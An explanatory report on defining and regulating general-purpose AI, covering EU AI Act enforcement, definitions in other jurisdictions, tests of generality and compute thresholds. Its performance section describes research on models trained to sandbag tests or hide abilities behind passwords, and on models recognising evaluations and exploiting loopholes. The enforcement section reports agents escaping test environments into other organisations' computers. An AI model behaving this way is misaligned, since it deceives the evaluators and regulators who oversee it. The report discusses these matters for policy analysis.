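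### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short and give companies little detail on how to, for example, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 sets out the details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. They promise to write down in advance how they will assess such risks and what level they will accept, and to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models.

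The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show compliance another way.

The Code is detailed but has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues point out that signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but that only harmonised technical standards create a formal presumption of conformity, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. In 2026 legislators removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid throughout the EU. The most detailed safety commitments in the European system therefore apply only to companies that accepted them.

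### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU. The maximum fine is the same as for most other breaches of the Act. These powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

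The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. An article on the legal website Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests had already been sent that week, and Mätzler's firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office.

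Some requests concerned safety. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked how developers of the most advanced models prevent people or AI from stealing them, how much access outside evaluators get, and how developers monitor use after release. Other requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had either failed to publish the required summary of their training content or ignored informal questions about copyright. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) later reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients.

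On 6 November 2026 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed during the summer that their agents had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, what had happened in Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some incidents from the press. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to these incidents.

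Virkkunen also told ECO and the other journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but it doesn't specify that outsiders must do it. The expectation of independent evaluators comes mainly from the Code, which allows exceptions. If a company that hasn't signed the safety chapter uses only its own staff, the Commission may have to argue that Article 55 requires outside evaluators even though the text doesn't say so.

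So far enforcement has consisted of letters, although Virkkunen has mentioned formal investigations as a possible next step. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

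*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years in total.

In 2026 legislators took another approach to systems with no fixed purpose, amending the Act to ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that it covers suppliers of systems intended to create such material, such as apps that promise to undress people in photographs. The ban also covers suppliers of systems for which such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how they work, if their safeguards don't reliably prevent it. It can therefore apply to a general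 image generator even if the terms of service forbid such images.

This rule depends on both purpose and capability. A supplier doesn't break it merely because its model could produce the material, but disclaiming that use isn't enough to avoid the rule. Under the French draft of 2022, a sentence in the instructions might have been enough to exempt a supplier, which was the draft's main weakness. The rule works because the legislators could specify the forbidden output precisely, which would be much harder for a harm such as unfair hiring.

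### Foundation, frontier and generative AI elsewhere

Other governments have regulated some of the same models under different names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation model". The definition required broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping people make biological weapons. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

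The word "frontier" entered policy at about the same time. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum that month, and the British government made frontier AI the subject of its summit at Bletchley Park in November. Unlike "foundation", which describes how other people build on a model, "frontier" compares a model with its rivals, so a model can stop being at the frontier without changing.

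American states have mostly adopted the newer term "frontier model". California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a compute threshold. Its definition of "foundation model" includes broad training data, design for "generality of output" and adaptability to many "distinctive tasks". This wording is almost identical to that of the European Parliament's 2023 draft, which the EU later dropped in favor of other wording.

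SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also regulate frontier developers. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports.

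China based its category on output. Its interim measures of August 2023 cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawful training data and keep prohibited content out of their results, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment. The measures do not apply to a company that uses a language model only internally, however many tasks the model can do.

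South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines three sets of requirements that could all apply to one company: rules for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare and lending, disclosure duties for generative AI, and safety duties for models above a compute threshold.

Two imaginary products show how much the choice of category matters: an app that only clones voices, and a language model with 5 billion parameters that answers questions on any subject. Both are available to the public in each place.

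| Rules | Voice-cloning app | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Not covered | Covered |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not covered | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered |
| China's generative AI measures | Covered | Covered |
| South Korea's duties for generative AI | Covered | Covered |

Only the European rules separate the two products by the breadth of their abilities. The American ones leave out both because neither is powerful enough, and the Asian ones include both because each generates content. (The EU also has labelling rules for synthetic audio, which don't depend on whether a model is general-purpose.)

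The newest official term, "super intelligence", also implies the most capable AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press describes as a voluntary agreement on self-policing. "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, a level of performance well beyond the definition of general-purpose AI. But the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose current models the EU already regulates as general-purpose.

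### Definitions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied how governments outside the United States and China define general-purpose AI. They chose 20 "middle-power" jurisdictions, meaning places that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. Five researchers read laws, official guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a related class, such as generative AI, or that responded to risks specific to it.

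Only 42 of the 101 documents contained a definition. Some had more than one, for a total of 52. All of the 20 jurisdictions except Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had at least one definition.

Schwab and colleagues compared each definition with six features, including large scale, training on unlabelled data and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Just over two-thirds of the definitions don't mention a variety of tasks, the central idea of generality. Many list types of content instead, such as text, images and sound. Eighteen definitions include none of the six features, because they define generative AI only by what it produces.

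A definition based on output includes some narrow systems, such as the voice-cloning app above, and may exclude broad ones, such as a model that controls many kinds of robot without generating content for people.

The finding is less stark if one counts jurisdictions instead of definitions. Of the 17 jurisdictions with definitions, 11 have at least one that mentions a variety of tasks. Most of these governments have therefore put the idea in writing, but often in a strategy or guidance document and not in binding law. Only five of the 20 binding laws and regulations in the study define general-purpose AI or something similar.

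Most definitions also do not make clear which companies they apply to. Half describe a model, only four describe a system in the EU's sense, and many of the rest mix the two or refer simply to "AI". The EU is the only jurisdiction in the sample that separates models from systems in binding law. It is also the only one that legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the EU scores highly partly because they drew their six features partly from the AI Act. They also chose the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. They also included documents that define only generative AI, which may have increased the share of definitions by output. When they repeated the main analysis without the 12 documents that qualified only in this way, their broader conclusion that most rules concern what people do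 with AI, not what models can do, still held.

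## How to tell a general-purpose system from a narrow one

Most definitions of general-purpose AI depend on how many tasks a system can do, but there is no agreed way to count tasks. A program that transcribes speech in fifty languages could be counted as doing one task or fifty. The EU's legal definition refers to tasks, but the EU then chose to estimate generality mainly from the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easier to measure.

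### Six definitions compared

The Council's definition of December 2022 relied on "generally applicable functions" and counted pattern detection as one of them. Uuk and colleagues warn that this might include linear regression, the method of finding the straight line that best fits a set of points. An estate agent can use it to predict house prices with an equation such as

price = *a* + *b* × floor area.

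Fitting a line to scattered data is a kind of pattern detection. A company that sells regression software intends its customers to use it for that, and they can do so in medicine, marketing or any other field. The software would also have to count as AI, and the Commission's later guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some uses of regression. Still, a definition of general-purpose AI should exclude a two-hundred-year-old statistical technique without relying on the definition of AI.

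*A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on tasks instead of functions. It covers a system that can do, or adapt to, "a range of distinct tasks", including some for which nobody "intentionally and specifically trained" it. GPT-3 qualifies because it could translate, although OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word. But developers now deliberately train language models to translate, write code and do arithmetic, and a model deliberately trained for every task it can do would fall outside the definition, even if it could do 500.

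Mozilla's Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan (2022) defined general-purpose systems as those that come "without a specific intended purpose" and can serve many purposes, including ones the original provider never foresaw. Because this definition depends on intended purpose, a supplier could escape it by naming a specific use.

Alex Engler and Andrea Renda (2022), of the think tank CEPS, described general-purpose AI as trained on "especially large datasets to perform many tasks", which makes it easy to adapt to more specific tasks. This describes current language models well, but it ties the category to a training method, so a system that learned many tasks from little data wouldn't fit.

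Nicolas Moës (2022), of the think tank The Future Society, preferred to call a system general-purpose if it scored above *x* per cent on a standard EU test of generality. He didn't specify *x*, and the European Benchmarking Institute that was supposed to run the test didn't exist. As a temporary measure, he suggested covering any system that people could reasonably foresee doing perhaps ten or more tasks from an official list without substantial modification.

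The Act's final definition, in Article 3(63), draws on several of these proposals. It applies to a model, so the interface around the model doesn't matter. The model must perform a "wide range of distinct tasks" competently, which excludes a model that attempts many tasks but does them badly. The phrase "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" makes the supplier's stated purpose irrelevant. The definition gives large-scale self-supervised training only as an example, and it exempts models still in research or development. But the Act doesn't specify how wide a "wide range" is, how well a model must perform to be competent, or when two tasks are distinct.

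| Definition | What has to be general | Does the supplier's intention matter? | Does the training matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, 2022 | Functions | Yes | No |
| Gutierrez and colleagues | Tasks | No | Yes, some tasks must go beyond it |
| Mozilla | Purposes | Yes | No |
| Engler and Renda | Tasks | No | Yes, it must use very large datasets |
| Moës | Test score, or tasks on a list | No | No |
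| AI Act, Article 3(63) | Tasks that the model does competently | No | No, it is only an example |

A survey of European start-ups by Andreas Liebl and Till Klein (2022) shows how little the Council's wording helped companies. Uuk and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the start-ups thought their product was a general-purpose system under the draft definition, and another 13 per cent weren't sure. Some may have been right, since a company that builds on a large language model can easily end up with a broad product, but nobody checked the companies' answers. It seems unlikely that nearly half of Europe's AI start-ups were selling broadly capable systems in 2022. Many of them probably had a narrow tool with customers in several industries.

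Uuk and colleagues therefore tried to make "distinct tasks" something a regulator could test. They describe four approaches, based on the number of tasks, performance, adaptability and emergence.

### Counting tasks

To count tasks, the EU would draw up a list, set a minimum number and check how many tasks on the list a system can do. Uuk and colleagues suggest several existing lists. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks, such as identifying legal moves in a chess position. O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, lists about 19,500 tasks that people do at work and about 300 broader work activities.

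Whether a system counts as general-purpose could depend on which task list is used. O*NET's detailed list has about 65 statements for every entry on the coarser one, and it treats recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate tasks. If the minimum is ten tasks, a program that does one job in ten slightly different ways could count as general-purpose on the detailed list and as narrow on the coarse one. Similarly, the LendingClub model's predictions of default on loans for cars, weddings and home repairs could count as one task or three.

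A developer could exploit this by describing its product's abilities broadly, or by blocking a few of them before the assessment and restoring them later. The EU would also have to employ experts to constantly update the list as people invent new tasks.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission concluded that it isn't feasible to list precisely which tasks a model must be able to perform to count as general-purpose, because models vary so much in what they can do and how people use them.

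### Measuring performance

Counting the tasks a system can attempt means little if it does them badly. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a simple autocomplete program, which could in theory write the rest of a complex report by suggesting one word after another. The report would be terrible, so report writing shouldn't count as one of the program's tasks.

A regulator who wanted to test performance would choose a benchmark for each task, decide what to measure and set a pass mark, which is the difficult part. In AlMarri and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-9B ranked borrowers better than chance but not as well as the specialised model. A lender would have good reason to prefer the specialised model, but it would be odd to say that Gemma can't do the task at all. The Act uses the word "competently" without setting a pass mark for any task.

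Developers usually want high scores, but a company that hopes to avoid regulation would have a reason to want low ones. It could train the model to fail certain tests, or choose a prompt that doesn't bring out the model's abilities. Teun van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that this is possible. They prompted language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general tests, and trained other models to hide particular abilities unless the user entered a password.

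Models can also distort test results without their developer's help. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them. Test questions also end up in training data, which raises scores without improving ability. A regulator would therefore need private, regularly renewed tests and enough access to the model to try several ways of getting a good answer from it.

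### Testing adaptability

Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a task it doesn't already do. A tester would pick new tasks, give the system an instruction or a few examples, and see whether its performance becomes acceptable. The tester could instead fine-tune the system with a fixed amount of data and computing time.

Uuk and colleagues contrast a face-recognition system, which is useless without a picture of a face, with a general-purpose system that can learn to classify new kinds of object. The contrast is clear if the tester uses only instructions and examples, but much less clear if the tester can fine-tune the system. Engineers have long retrained image classifiers built for everyday objects to recognise skin cancer or plant diseases, and almost any neural network can learn some new task with enough new data. A useful test would therefore need to limit how much help the system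 gets.

The tester also needs to know what the developer trained the model on, since a task isn't new if the training data contained thousands of examples of it. The wording of the prompt can also greatly affect the score. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a set of arithmetic word problems, and it answered 17.7 per cent correctly. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the same model answered 78.7 per cent correctly. A regulator who tried only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

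A developer could make a model look less adaptable by putting it behind a restrictive interface and preventing fine-tuning. Regulators also shouldn't rely on a product's stated use, because players of the fantasy game AI Dungeon got GPT-3 to do other things. The game would probably have been a fixed-purpose system under Mozilla's definition, but it would have been general-purpose under Gutierrez and colleagues' definition, because players could adapt it to tasks nobody had customised it for. The Act would consider the game and the model separately, and treat GPT-3 as a general-purpose model whatever the game was for.

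Later experiments suggest that hidden abilities are hard to remove entirely. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to act like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples was often enough to recover the full ability. This works only if the tester can change the model's weights or persuade the developer to do it, but it makes adaptability the hardest of the four tests for a developer to cheat.

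### Looking for emergence

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if small models don't have it and larger ones do. Testing for this requires models with the same design but different sizes. If the small ones perform no better than chance on a task and the large ones suddenly do well, the ability has emerged. Wei and colleagues counted more than 100 examples in language models, including modified arithmetic and questions about physics.

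Uuk and colleagues considered emergence relevant because nobody can limit a system to a fixed set of tasks if some of its abilities are unexpected. They also recognized that a regulator can't always identify such a system in advance. Usually only the developer has models of several sizes to compare, and it could avoid the test by training just one or by not checking for emergent abilities. So they treated emergence as good evidence of a general-purpose system, but did not treat its absence as evidence of a narrow one.

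Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these sudden jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the marker accepts only a perfect answer, the expected score is

*p*¹⁰.

When *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and both scores look like complete failure. When *p* reaches 0.9, the score is 35 per cent. The model has improved steadily, but a graph of perfect answers stays almost flat and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers. When they used scores that gave partial credit, the jumps they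 examined mostly became smooth curves.

Their critics reply that people often need a perfect answer. A nearly correct sum is still wrong, so a model whose accuracy rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent has become more useful, even if *p* improved smoothly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) also found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error in pretraining fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Scoring seems to explain many of the examples, but probably not all.

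The dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly or gradually as models get larger matters more for forecasting than for classification. A finished model that can translate, write code and explain a contract is general-purpose either way. A chess program that improved suddenly as it got larger would still be narrow if it played only chess.

Uuk and colleagues think a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four tests, although they also write that the tests work best together. The "any one" rule would be risky if one of the tests were weak, because a narrow program that passed a task count based on a very detailed list would qualify even if it failed the other three tests.

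### Compute as a substitute

The Commission chose a fifth approach. It estimates whether a model is general-purpose from its training compute, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), and from the kind of output the model produces. For a typical language model, researchers estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, it performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those *N* is the number in use.)

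A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

and one with 405 billion parameters and the same data needs about

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These are roughly the sizes of the smallest and largest models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family of 2024.

| Rule | Threshold | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
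|---|---|---|---|
| EU sign of a general-purpose model, if the model also generates language, or images or video from text | 10²³ | Above | Above |
| US Executive Order 14110 for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | 10²³ | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| US Executive Order 14110 for other models (revoked), California's SB 53, South Korea's safety duties | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |

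The smaller model would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. With 15 trillion tokens, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10²⁶.

Only the first of these thresholds is about generality. The higher ones identify the most capable general-purpose models. A very large chess program, for example, wouldn't qualify under SB 53 because it isn't a foundation model. President Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models because they are usually much smaller than language models, and a dangerous one could fall far below 10²⁶.

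### What the Commission's guidelines do

The guidelines of July 2025 aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It chose 10²³ because that is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A recital in the Act already describes models of at least that size as general-purpose if they are trained with large-scale self-supervision. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, the Commission first proposed 10²². It raised the threshold after finding that the models in its original examples that fell below 10²³ came from academic and non-profit researchers, who weren't the intended targets.

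The Commission added the condition on output because it thinks language gives a model an unusually wide range of abilities. A model that generates text or speech can use words to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission accepts that image and video generators are usually narrower, but includes them because they can produce a wide range of pictures on request.

Compute is easy to estimate, and developers know it before training begins. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. But compute is an indirect measure because it describes how a model was made, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics", meaning what the model can do.

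Two of the examples in the guidelines' annex show the difference. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so its compute is 7.5 × 10²², just below the threshold. Model C has 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, so its compute is 1.3 × 10²³, just above it. The recital's test of a billion parameters would reverse these results. The Commission doesn't name the models, but the figures match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. Their developers reported scores of about 69 and 53 per cent on a common test of general knowledge, so Model A appears to be more capable even though it falls below the threshold.

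The guidelines do allow for mistakes in both directions. A model that meets the criterion but can't competently do a wide range of tasks isn't general-purpose, and a model that fails it can still qualify if it is unusually broad. The Commission gives eight examples of narrow models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

- transcribing speech
- generating speech from text
- increasing the resolution of images
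- filling in damaged parts of images
- playing chess or video games
- modelling weather or physical systems
- generating music from prompts and lyrics
- generating sound effects

By the Commission's own account, six of the eight examples meet the criterion, which suggests that they are general-purpose, and someone has to look at their tasks to see that they aren't. (The chess and weather models don't meet the criterion because they don't produce the right kind of output.) These examples show that anyone with an unusual model still has to consider the range of distinct tasks it can perform. The Commission chose them to illustrate exceptions, so they can't be used to estimate how often the criterion fails.

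The criterion works well as a first filter. Almost every large language model will pass it, and few people would dispute the result. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which around the time of the guidelines had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might have been.

A developer could still try to stay below a compute threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The developer must count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model. A company could therefore use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model and sell a smaller model distilled from it that counts as below 10²⁵. The Commission could designate the smaller model as carrying systemic risk anyway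 if it was capable enough. Simply splitting training into stages would not keep a model below the threshold, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model.

Time also weakens a fixed threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. A review had been on its list of priorities in February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would exclude older and weaker models, but better training methods also allow new models to do more with less computation. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have increasingly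 come from refining models after pretraining and giving them more computing power when people use them. Training compute leaves out the computation during use. (Whether any technical threshold belongs in law is a separate argument.)

### Measures from research

Researchers have also tried to define generality without an official list of tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) proposed a formula that covers every task a computer could simulate:

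Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all μ in *E*.

Here π is the agent being tested. Each μ is an environment, which could be anything from guessing coin tosses to running a company, and *E* is the set of all computable environments with bounded rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in Υ (upsilon), the agent's total score.

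Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the other two scores 0.25. A generalist that gets 0.6 in all three scores

0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32) ≈ 0.24.

The specialist scores slightly higher. The formula rewards breadth across the full range of environments, since no specialist can do well in most of them, but it gives simple environments most of the weight. It also combines breadth and performance in one number, so a regulator who wants to measure only breadth would have to separate them. A more basic problem is that no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Researchers can approximate the formula with a sample of simple environments, but they then have to choose the sample, which is again a list of tasks.

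In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they score models on ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, which they took from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a model earns points by passing tests similar to those psychologists give people.

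GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These scores are from 2025, and more recent models would presumably do better. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total, which isn't a percentage of human ability and gives memory storage and mathematics equal weight for no obvious reason.

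GPT-4 was plainly general-purpose even though it scored only 27 points, and a perfect score would show AGI only to people who accept this definition. Sarma and colleagues instead define AGI by the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may come from how the survey framed its questions, and some from the time needed to put the technology to use. But even closely related definitions clearly produce very different estimates.

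### Six difficult cases

The table below applies the four tests and the Commission's guidelines to six kinds of product. The results are judgements, since there is no official list of tasks or pass mark. The legal assistant is a large language model that a company has fine-tuned on contracts and court decisions. The bundle is a voice assistant with a separate narrow program for each task, such as setting timers, recognising songs and giving directions.

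| Product | Number of tasks | Performance | Adaptability | Emergence | General-purpose under the 2025 guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | One for each fitted equation | Can be good on that task | None without new data and refitting | None | No |
| Face recogniser | One, or a few closely related ones | Good on faces | Low without retraining | Not expected | No |
| Protein-structure model | One or several, depending on the list | Good on several biological tasks | Considerable within biology | Unclear | Probably not, as it does not generate language |
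| Bundle of narrow tools | As many as there are tools | Good if each tool is good | None without adding a tool | None | No, unless one of the models inside is |
| Fine-tuned legal assistant | Few on sale, probably many in the model | Good on legal work, needs testing elsewhere | High if users can write their own prompts | Whatever the original model had | Yes, for the model inside |
| Chatbot | Many | Good on many, but uneven | High | Reported, but disputed | Yes, for the model inside |

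The tests agree about linear regression, the face recogniser and the chatbot. The other three products show what the tests leave open.

A bundle of narrow tools, such as a voice assistant, can do many tasks, and its users may not notice any difference from a general-purpose system. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* distinguishes doing many tasks from being able to do tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system. The voice assistant might handle a hundred kinds of request, but someone has to build another tool to add one more. Detecting this difference would require testing adaptability rather than counting tasks. The EU AI Act excludes the bundle for a more technical reason, because even its definition of a general-purpose *system* requires a general-purpose model inside.

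Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model usually becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, that means training on roughly 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of legal documents to make the legal assistant would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original computation. So the company that makes the assistant wouldn't become a model provider, and the original model remains general-purpose.

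Protein-structure models are the most contested case. Bengio and colleagues count several molecular models as general-purpose AI, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2, which works with DNA. They do so because scientists can adapt models like these to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them and designing new peptides (short chains of amino acids). These models don't meet the Commission's criterion, because they don't generate language or turn text into pictures. Evo 2's developers used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, twenty times the EU threshold, so it fails the criterion only because of its outputs.

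Both positions are defensible. A biologist would see finding a binding site and designing a peptide as different jobs that used to need different software, while a legislator thinking of chatbots may see them as one specialised subject. The Commission could still classify such a model as general-purpose by exception, but it would then have to decide whether those jobs are distinct tasks.

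## What goes unregulated when rules cover only fixed-purpose systems

Since the line between narrow and general-purpose AI is hard to draw, a legislature might do without it and regulate only systems with a stated use, such as CV-screening tools and medical devices. The European Commission proposed roughly this in 2021. The argument that such a law misses something important makes five claims:

1. Legal duties attach to a stated purpose, and a general-purpose model has none, or its provider can disclaim one.
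2. The duties then fall on a company further down the chain, which can't inspect or change the model.
3. Testing each application misses abilities that nobody intended.
4. A fault in one model recurs in every product built on it.
5. Some harm occurs before there is any application.

Wang and colleagues provide much of the evidence, although they generally want regulators to concentrate on applications. They describe four ways general-purpose AI differs from task-specific AI. General-purpose models have so many uses that they make poor targets for regulation, they are harder to evaluate, they create legal problems that task-specific tools rarely raised, and they reach the public through a longer chain of companies.

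### Models without a stated purpose

Under the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, OpenAI could have avoided the duties for high-risk systems by not specifying an intended use for GPT-3. Boine and Rolnick give examples of harm that a list of high-risk uses would miss. Lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot had made up. ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement. Replika, a companion chatbot, encouraged a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021.

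Replika had a stated purpose, companionship, but it wasn't on the list. Legislators could add it without regulating the underlying model. They couldn't do the same for ChatGPT, because an entry for "answering questions" would cover almost everything.

Wang and colleagues add that general-purpose models raise problems beyond the usual concerns about fair decisions. A model's output can copy a protected work, defame someone or imitate a real person's voice in a fraudulent phone call. A model might also help people make chemical or biological weapons by collecting and explaining scattered research, though they would still need materials and laboratory skill. Each problem has its own laws and experts. Copyright lawyers argue about originality and fair use, while weapons control relies on restricting materials and acting before the evidence is certain.

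The law doesn't have to accept a supplier's account of what its system is for. For example, the EU's 2026 ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent also covers general image generators whose safeguards are too weak. According to the law firm William Fry, the ban's recitals give examples of adequate safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

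The claim is right about laws that depend on a system's stated purpose. But legislators can write purpose-based laws that also cover foreseeable results, if they can name those results in advance.

Rules could instead apply to the model itself, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model's many uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as size and training compute. They expect rules based on these properties to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

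### A company that can't inspect or change the model

Suppose a software firm with 12 employees sells hospitals a tool that reads a patient's notes before discharge and warns of dangerous combinations of medicines. The firm rents access to a language model from a much larger company and has written the instructions, interface and some filters. Because doctors use the warnings to decide on treatment, the tool is a medical device under EU law, and the firm must already show that it is safe and works as claimed. The AI Act's high-risk duties for such devices start in August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

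The firm tests the tool on 600 records that pharmacists have already checked, and it misses nothing serious. If *p* is the true share of records in which it would miss something serious, the probability of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰,

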